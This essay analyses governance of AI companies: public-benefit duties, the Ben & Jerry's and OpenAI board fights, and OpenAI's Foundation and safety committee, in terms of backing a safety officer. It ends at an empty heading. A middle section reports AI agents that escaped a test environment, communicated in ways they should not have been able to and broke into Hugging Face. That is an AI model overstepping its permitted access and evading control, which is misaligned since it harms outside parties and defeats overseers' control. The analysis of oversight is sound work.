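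Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up a similar status in Nevada the year after adopting it. When xAI incorporated in 2023, The Decoder reported that Nevada law would require a yearly outside assessment and a public report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records showing that xAI dropped the status in May 2024. TipRanks reports that xAI had dropped it by 9 May and did not restore it when merging with X, formerly Twitter.

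All the later accounts rely on one CNBC report, so their agreement adds little evidence, but CNBC used public filings that anyone can check. A Dailymotion summary of the report adds that Musk's lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025. If that is right, the company's own lawyer went a year without noticing that it had changed its legal purpose.

The xAI case shows that a closely controlled company can abandon a public purpose before outsiders have a chance to object. But Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, and nobody has reported that xAI dropped its public-benefit status to get past a safety objection. Anthropic, as a listed company, could hardly keep the required shareholder vote secret.

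### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI's charter contains a stricter rule, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware made a condition of letting the company restructure in October 2025. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ..." (Delaware News, the state's news service, 2025).

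| | Ordinary Delaware company | Ordinary PBC | OpenAI, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors weigh | Shareholders' financial interests, and other interests so far as they serve these | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | The mission only |
| Can they stop a release at a lasting cost to shareholders? | Only with a financial justification | Yes | Yes |
| Must they stop a release that the safety officer refuses? | No | No | Only if they think the mission requires it |

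How much this helps a safety officer depends on what the mission means. OpenAI's is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and that the 2025 filing no longer mentioned safety. A director who considers only this mission could conclude in good faith that a release would do more good than harm. Revenue could also count indirectly in favor of the release, because it would pay for research that the mission includes.

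It is also unclear what "safety and security" covers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) applies the rule to every decision of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of the Foundation's board that can require safety measures, including halting a release. It also applies the rule to the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The rule would almost certainly cover a blocked release if the SSC had taken it up, but it might not cover the officer's suspension, since management could call that a staffing matter. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had never publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase.

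The memorandum gives the safety officer no enforcement rights. The attorney general can take disputes under it to a San Francisco court, but the other party to it is the nonprofit, so enforcement would be indirect. In an earlier letter, Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could police the mission only through the nonprofit's board. The Foundation can remove the PBC's directors if it thinks they have ignored the clause.

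A shareholder might try to sue under the charter. It is unclear whether the 2% threshold and the safe harbour would apply. The statute attaches both to the duty to balance, which OpenAI's clause replaces with a single aim. If a court decided that neither applied, the clause would be considerably stronger than an ordinary PBC duty.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The break-in is good evidence that OpenAI made poor safety decisions, but much weaker evidence that it violated the clause, because it does not show whether directors considered profit, or considered the matter at all.

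### The refused release

If the refused-release case arose at an ordinary PBC, the statute would not pause the release, keep the officer in the job or require the board to meet. If the directors did meet, they could back the officer or let the override stand, and either decision would probably survive a lawsuit.

A lawsuit would also be slow. MPower's committee approved its deal in March 2025, shareholders sued in August, and the judge ruled in July 2026, sixteen months after the approval. Shareholders could ask for an emergency order, which a court can grant within days, but they would have to persuade the judge that they were likely to win despite the safe harbour, using whatever evidence they could gather before the release.

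OpenAI's directors would have to disregard shareholders' profits when reviewing the override. Suppose the release would earn $500 million and carry a small risk of serious harm. An ordinary PBC board could count the $500 million as a benefit to shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors would have to weigh the risk against what the release would do for humanity. Management would lose its most obvious argument, but the chief executive could still tell the directors that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The clause also applies only when directors make a decision, so the model would be released on schedule unless the board or the SSC stepped in.

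## What happened when private mission guardians used their powers

OpenAI's mission-only clause helps a safety officer only if directors are willing to act against the chief executive or the investors. These directors are mission guardians, people or bodies within a company's structure whose job is to protect its stated purpose against owners or management. Guardians at two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, have openly fought owners or management over that purpose. Both groups lost, and nearly all of their members lost their seats.

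### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for progressive politics, in 2000. The sale agreement created an independent board to protect the company's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the terms from the merger documents. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own colleagues and successors, and nobody could remove one of the nine unless a majority of them requested it. Unilever appointed the other two directors.

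The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged would damage that integrity. In the merger agreement, the parties also agreed that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction. These written powers were far stronger than any that a PBC charter gives a safety officer.

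Unilever kept control of finance and operations at Ben & Jerry's. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting one or two board members, and every employee ultimately reported to the chief executive.

For two decades, the directors kept their disputes with Unilever private, though they considered suing more than once. By the board's own account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

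In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, who held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel, kept selling in the settlements. He apparently had little choice, since Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they are. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that his licence would expire at the end of 2022.

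The directors had wanted a statement that did not mention further sales in Israel. The chief executive, Unilever's appointee, had a line added promising that the company would stay in the country "through a different arrangement". He controlled the website, so the directors sent NBC a separate statement disowning the announcement.

At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors had announced their decision 17 months before it could take effect, and Unilever undid it 11 months after the announcement.

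The board went to court on 5 July 2022, after the transfer had closed, and asked for an emergency order, but Zinger kept the business. A settlement that December included $5 million for human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed about her choices. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had acted reasonably in refusing the first of them. That November, the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its donations and public statements.

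### How the independent directors lost their seats

In 2025 Unilever removed David Stever as chief executive of Ben & Jerry's. Fortune (2026) reported that Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing him for supporting the subsidiary's political activism. If the accusation is right, Stever is the closest match in this history to the suspended safety officer, because he lost his job for siding with the guardians. The guardians could not keep him in the job, since they had only a right to be consulted about appointing a chief executive.

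Unilever also stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

The new parent, Magnum, used the bylaws to get rid of the independent directors without asking the nine to remove anyone. It imposed a nine-year limit on service that counted years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing, which left only Magnum's two appointees.

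The former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation won permission to join the suit in March 2026. Magnum replied that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and that it would keep funding the foundation.

On 21 August a federal judge dismissed major portions of the case against Unilever, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company's "heart and soul" was at stake. Part of the lawsuit survives, but the independent directors had been gone for seven months when the judge ruled.

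### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's guardians had much more power. In 2023 the directors of its nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit company and chose their own successors. OpenAI had told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors told Sam Altman that they were removing him as chief executive and from the board. The four were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The sixth director, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

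Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. Microsoft pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, as did other investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

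On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would lead a new AI research team there. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

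Microsoft's offer ruined the directors' bargaining position. Their last resort was to let OpenAI collapse, but its engineers would then have built similar models at Microsoft, where the directors had no say. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to meetings.

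Dismissing a popular chief executive is a much bigger step than holding back one model. If the directors had only blocked a release and reinstated a suspended officer, most of the staff might have complained and stayed. This is uncertain, though, because employees and investors could have made the same threats.

### What the witnesses said under oath

Much more about the directors' reasons came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Reuters reported that Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had long talked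 with Murati about removing Altman.

Murati's own complaint was that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. She did not believe he was telling the truth. If she is right, even the chief technology officer could not rely on management's account of whether a safety check applied, and an outside backer of a safety officer would have had even less information.

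Altman disputed this account, telling the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

All these witnesses had their own conduct to defend, and they were recalling events from more than two years earlier. Still, two directors and a senior executive gave similar accounts under oath, so the complaint about Altman's candour deserves more weight than it had in 2023. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that verdict concerned OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins and did not decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

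### DeepMind and the guardian that Google never created

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their talks with Google had ended without one.

The timing of the request probably mattered. Ben & Jerry's got its independent board while Unilever still needed to close the purchase, whereas DeepMind was negotiating with a company that already owned and funded it. A safety officer's supporters would have more leverage before a big investment than after it, when the investors already have what they wanted.

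### Fried and Reiter's case against guardians whom investors cannot remove

Critics usually say that mission guardians do too little, gradually letting profit override the mission because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, think guardians may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that investors can hold ordinary directors accountable by replacing them or tying their pay to profits, but that guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. No pay scheme can reward these guardians for benefiting humanity, because that goal is too open-ended to measure. The guardians may therefore hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

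Fried and Reiter find that both confrontations backfired on the directors. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales of the ice cream in Israel, but their campaign ended with a permanent right to sell it there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, at least partly over safety in Fried and Reiter's reading. Altman returned to his job, while Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to found competitors.

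Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They expect the threat of dismissal to stop guardians from acting unreasonably. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was subject to a kill switch when they wrote in May 2026, before the company's shares were listed.

They concede that guardians can work well for long periods and that a kill switch also weakens guardians' ability to protect the public. They also say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully protected from investors. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

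### How much two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no such investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities want the companies to make money. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave two examples of guardians whom investors could not dismiss.

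Both arrangements broke down, but two cases are weak evidence of a 100% failure rate. If such arrangements failed only half the time, a quarter of samples of two would still show two failures. The record looks better when measured in years, with two breakdowns in roughly 25 years of operation. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its open breakdown, and OpenAI about four. Anthropic adds almost no evidence that such arrangements work, because nobody has reported investors using its kill switch, and Fried and Reiter admit that they don't know why the company has avoided a breakdown.

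The harm to investors is less clear than Fried and Reiter suggest. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, cutting its market value by almost $10 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the news report they cite blamed the fall on rising commodity prices. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but avoided it, and the company was worth $852 billion by the time of the 2026 trial.

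Both sets of guardians failed in their immediate aims. Ben & Jerry's directors failed because Unilever could give away the Israeli business over their objections, and OpenAI's failed because the company's staff could leave. Both boards had too little control over what happened next, so it is odd to conclude that they had too much protection. Fried and Reiter make part of this point in a footnote, where they suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power.

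Those directors weren't really irremovable either, since Magnum forced them out with two bylaw changes. Fried and Reiter answer that the legality of those changes is in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. That is a fair reply about the years in which the damage happened, but it is less reassuring to a safety officer, who would learn how well the backer was protected only after the fight had started.

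The later testimony also complicates their account of OpenAI. Toner's main complaints were about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Directors with no mission to protect might dismiss a chief executive for the same reasons.

The same events support the opposite criticism. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, emphasizes that Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" put Altman back after the nonprofit board had fired him. That suggests OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. On this reading, the directors had lost control, rather than overreached as Fried and Reiter believe. This reading is more useful for a safety officer because it explains why the power to fire the chief executive was not enough.

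### Whether a guardian whom investors can dismiss is any use

A safety officer most needs a backer when a refusal is expensive, which is also when investors are most likely to use a kill switch. Suppose the officer refuses ten times, and investors would tolerate six of the refusals and oppose the other four. A guardian who backs down whenever investors object would uphold only the six. But a board elected by those investors would also have little reason to overrule the officer in those six cases, so the guardian would have added nothing.

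Fried and Reiter answer that investors would probably not use the switch "when humanity is actually at risk", partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. This assumes investors could recognize the danger. In the refused-release case, the officer and the chief executive disagree about the danger, and most investors would hear about it from the chief executive. They might dismiss the guardians because they sincerely believed the risk was imaginary.

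A kill switch that is slow and hard to use would do less damage. If organizing the vote took two months, the guardians could block a release due in two weeks and reinstate the officer before it was held. Investors might then find that the delay had cost them little and drop the matter. But guardians who expected to lose their seats afterwards would probably consider that during those two weeks.

There needs to be a way to remove bad guardians. Fried and Reiter argue that the Ben & Jerry's board exceeded its mandate, because the merger agreement tied it to the company's historical social mission and the articles called that mission "nonpartisan". The board maintained that its decision fell within its responsibilities. Such a dispute is a good reason to let someone judge the guardians, but not necessarily the people who lose money when the guardians say no. For instance, a court could remove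 guardians for misconduct, or removal could require the agreement of a second independent body.

### What the guardians lacked besides formal authority

Staff loyalty decided the OpenAI case. While Altman was out, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to an exhibit that Fortune described. Many employees also owned shares in the company and stood to lose money if it collapsed. At Ben & Jerry's, the staff worked for Unilever's appointee, whatever they thought of the board. A backer that freezes a release similarly depends on engineers not to release the model, and it would help to agree the procedure with them before a dispute begins.

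The other side could use money to outlast the guardians. The Ben & Jerry's directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had stopped paying them, and the foundation they supported later lost its income. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. That may be true of the mission, but few of the 700 people who signed the letter seem to have wanted to work at a much poorer OpenAI. A safety officer's backer could avoid the Ben & Jerry's directors' problem by having its own fund, fully paid in advance, to cover salaries and lawyers during a fight, but replacing Microsoft would have taken billions.

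OpenAI's directors also had no public explanation ready. Sutskever had a year's worth of evidence, but the announcement gave only a sentence about candour, and employees had to guess at the rest. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about it and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. A safety officer's backer should have a written case ready on the first day. If some of the evidence described how to misuse the model, it might be too dangerous to publish, so trusted outsiders would need to have seen it already and be willing to vouch for it.

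An outside ally might have given the directors more time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, but they do not appear in Fried and Reiter's account of the five days. At Ben & Jerry's, the outsiders with power mostly sided against the board. Seven Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision, and the Biden administration rejected the wider boycott movement. Neither company's guardians had allies like Rickover's senators, who could impose serious consequences on his opponents.

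## OpenAI's nonprofit parent

The attorneys general of California and Delaware apparently stayed out of the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, but they used their authority over OpenAI's nonprofit in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They allowed the change on conditions that kept the nonprofit in control and confirmed that one of the nonprofit's committees could halt a model release. The committee's power would be very useful to a safety officer if management overrode the officer's refusal to approve a release. But the committee has no known power over the officer's job, and nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board.

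### Who controls OpenAI

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the company, called Class N. As long as it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. These terms come from the memorandum that the nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General on 27 October 2025. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue most new shares that vote on directors, which makes it harder for management to dilute the Foundation's control. It doesn't need approval to issue Class B shares in acquisitions and similar deals, or to increase the number of Class B shares authorized.

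Other shareholders have less power than the Foundation over the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow ownership, even this would be difficult, because the Foundation holds 26% and Microsoft 27%, and the remaining 47% could not reach two-thirds without one of them. The Foundation would choose the replacements for any directors removed.

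Shareholders do not control the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because it is a committee of the Foundation's board. The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, so a chief executive could not overcome an objection just by citing the test results.

The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. If a release needs the committee's approval, rather than going ahead unless the committee objects, management has to supply the evidence. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

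### Information, staff and notice

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the board's regular information and anything else it gets about safety. This access is good, but it depends on what management tells the board. If the chief executive kept a safety officer's warning from the directors, Kolter would not receive it through them.

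The committee could also use the Foundation's right to the company's resources. The company must supply staff, research and models for free when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. The committee could ask for engineers to repeat a disputed safety test, though the engineers would still work for the chief executive who wanted to release the model.

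It is unclear whether the committee has used this right. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, which has campaigned against the restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March and still had no chief executive. Company employees may help the committee without a public announcement, so the lack of public evidence proves little by itself. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

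The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a new mission, a change of control or any material cut in its Class N rights. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how many days.

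None of these terms requires anyone to tell the attorney general that a chief executive has overridden or suspended a safety officer. The attorney general's regular meetings might not reveal this either, because the memorandum provides for none with the SSC. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter.

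### How an attorney general could enforce the conditions

A charity has no shareholders to defend its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to do so. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Because the public has no right to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, the nonprofit gives the public a legal representative it would otherwise lack.

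Under charity law, an attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain says this could in principle cover directors who failed to remove company directors for undermining the mission, or committee members who released a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The commercial reasons would be hard to prove. Committee members who had read the safety officer's warning and sincerely judged the model safe would have a good defence, even if they were wrong.

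California could also sue over a breach of the memorandum. A lawsuit would be easiest over conditions that anyone can check, such as the duty to publish an annual report. The conditions that matter most to a safety officer are vaguer, because they depend on what counts as a "reasonable" request for staff or an "effective" approval right. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the approval contract, so his lawyers should know more about the committee's powers than the public does.

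If OpenAI misled the attorney general, he might try to reopen the whole restructuring. His agreement not to object to it relied on OpenAI's statements being accurate, and he reserved all his rights. But this larger threat would be hard to believe over a single release, because disrupting a company worth more than $1 trillion would also hurt the charity he is supposed to protect.

California's own interests are mixed as well. The California Attorney General's memorandum begins by crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep both its headquarters in California. An official who wanted to support a costly refusal would have to consider that the company might threaten to leave, though it would have to give 21 days' notice before moving.

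### Two formal delays and no pushback

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". In many other cases, he said, the committee asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

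This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, though he was defending his own committee's record. It suggests that at least some models wait for a final review, which is better than leaving the committee to discover an imminent release and object in time. The informal delays may be more encouraging than the two formal ones, because they suggest that the committee can change the company's plans without a confrontation.

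Kolter did not publicly identify the delayed models or say how long the delays lasted. A three-day delay before an announcement would do the company little harm, but a three-month delay could lose it customers. Because management did not push back, the testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release when management is willing to wait, but almost no evidence about whether it could do so if the chief executive refused to comply.

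OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not clearly fill this gap, because the company's public explanation leaves open whether the committee asked for the decision, approved it or had no part in it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping the model within its authorization and avoiding "laziness" when a task became difficult, CBS News reported. Management also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product.

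Management sometimes accepts a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This is OpenAI's own account, and it presents the pause as the company's decision. It makes a dispute between management and the committee seem less likely, but it doesn't show who would win.

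### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known failure under the committee's oversight happened before any release. Agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI took about a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

According to Not For Private Gain, staff had noticed as early as May that agents were communicating in ways they should not have been able to. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the server and resumed the tests three days later. A safety officer with the power to stop a training run or test could have used it at any of these points.

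Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these warnings. Either it was poorly informed, or it knew and apparently failed to get the tests stopped. Both possibilities would be worrying, but one break-in can't show how often the committee prevents others. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they probably did to a few part-time directors. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation, which is sensible, although the investigation may also have to examine the committee's own part in the company's safety failures.

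The incident also shows that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, can't prevent a model from causing harm during training or testing. The committee's mandate covers development as well as deployment, so it could probably require the company to stop an internal test. To do that in time, it would need people watching the tests every day, because there is no final review before each test.

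OpenAI's written procedures did not reflect this structure either. Its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain pointed this out in September 2026, after OpenAI had promised to update the framework. An employee who followed the framework during a dispute might not have known that the committee could intervene.

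Outside evaluators could help with the lack of information. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the assessors could report directly to the committee, a safety officer would not need the chief executive to pass on the evidence.

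California has opened an investigation into the break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the new arrangement. It cites a Politico report of 4 September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. That is fairly quick for a government investigation, but much too slow to affect a release due in two weeks.

### The second nonprofit-only director

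The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, did not serve on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

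In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, describing these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify. His views on the risk make him a committee member who is very likely to take a safety officer's warning seriously.

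Christiano's expertise also makes it harder for management to mislead the committee about a model. He is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. But he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI, so he doesn't give the committee an easy route to the government.

No existing director gave up a seat on the company's board for the appointment, because OpenAI added a new person to the Foundation's board. California's memorandum calls for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI's *our structure* said that a second director would "transition" to that role. This wording could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. But the appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the condition, and even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts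 that it meets California's.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due by late October 2026, could have been another source on the committee's work. The company had not published it by early September, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Even a report published on time might not cover the committee's work, because the memorandum requires it to show progress towards the mission and does not mention the committee.

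### Nine directors on both boards

After Christiano joined, the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. They include Altman, the chief executive whom the Foundation may one day need to overrule. Because the two boards overlap so much, having a second one adds very little to a safety officer's chance of finding support.

If the company's nine directors vote five to four to let an override stand, the Foundation's board could still side with the officer by six to five. This would happen if each of the nine voted the same way at the Foundation and both Kolter and Christiano supported the officer. If the nine split six to three for management, management would win the Foundation's vote by six to five. Kolter and Christiano can therefore change the result only when the company's board splits five to four. Before Christiano's appointment, Kolter's vote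 could at best have produced a tie.

Directors who serve on both boards owe different duties on each, so they could change their votes between meetings. The conditions require them to take annual training in the difference, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer. But on safety, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is also their concern at the Foundation, so they would have little legal reason to reach a different conclusion the second time.

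Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted such ties for six of the ten directors who served before Christiano, including Altman, who has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added the heads of Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

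OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to make the mission and commercial success "advance together" and "avoid fragmented governance". This is reasonable, because directors who already know the company's plans need less briefing in an emergency, and two separate boards might fight for years, as Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors did. But a chief executive who has persuaded the company's board has also persuaded most of the Foundation's board. When it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation argued that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", which seems a better argument for adding outsiders than for keeping nine shared directors.

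### What a refusal would cost the Foundation

The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company it oversees. It has $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. If nearly all of that is its stake in OpenAI, a 1% fall in the company's value would cost it about $1.7 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion on charitable work over the next year, so even a small fall could cost it more than a year of giving.

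The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but they could still tell themselves that money for the Foundation serves the mission. However, a disastrous release could cost the Foundation far more money than a delay would, and its directors do not personally profit from the gains. The incentive is a concern, but probably less important than the overlap between the boards.

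After a stock market listing, OpenAI's directors would see within hours how much blocking a release had reduced the company's market value. OpenAI filed listing papers in June 2026 and now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The company had also raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally sought in its latest private funding round. A chief executive trying to raise money would have more reason to resist a decision to block a release.

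The listing doesn't have to weaken the Foundation's formal powers, because OpenAI could sell ordinary shares and leave the Class N shares unchanged. Giving the new investors votes on directors would normally require the Foundation's approval, and California would get 21 days' notice of any material cut in the Foundation's rights. But new shares could reduce the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell from 26% to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director, compared with 90% before.

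Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would both survive the listing. The prospectus would probably have to describe those rights in some detail. Investors might then learn more about the committee's power to stop a release than the public learned from the restructuring.

### The refused release

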